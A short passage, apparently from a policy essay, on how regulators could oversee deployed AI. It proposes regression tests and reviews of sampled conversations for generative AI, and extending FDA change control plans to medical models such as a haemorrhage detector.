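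The rules are also weakest for generative AI, which is the hardest kind of model to monitor. US bank guidance excludes it, and the FDA is still discussing how to regulate it in medical devices. Companies already offer generative AI to the public, and regulators could require regression tests and reviews of sampled conversations without further research. There is some reason to wait before writing more detailed rules, since rules based on immature methods could force firms to collect useless numbers.

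Regulators could extend the FDA's change control plans to conventional models that stay the same. Before sale, the maker of a haemorrhage detector would state how many scans radiologists will reread at each hospital, how far sensitivity may fall, and what the company will do if it falls further. As a possible reward, the American Hospital Association has suggested letting vendors with detailed monitoring plans obtain clearance for more uses with fewer applications. The FDA would have to reject plans with lenient limits or too few labels, so it would need staff who can check the statistics.
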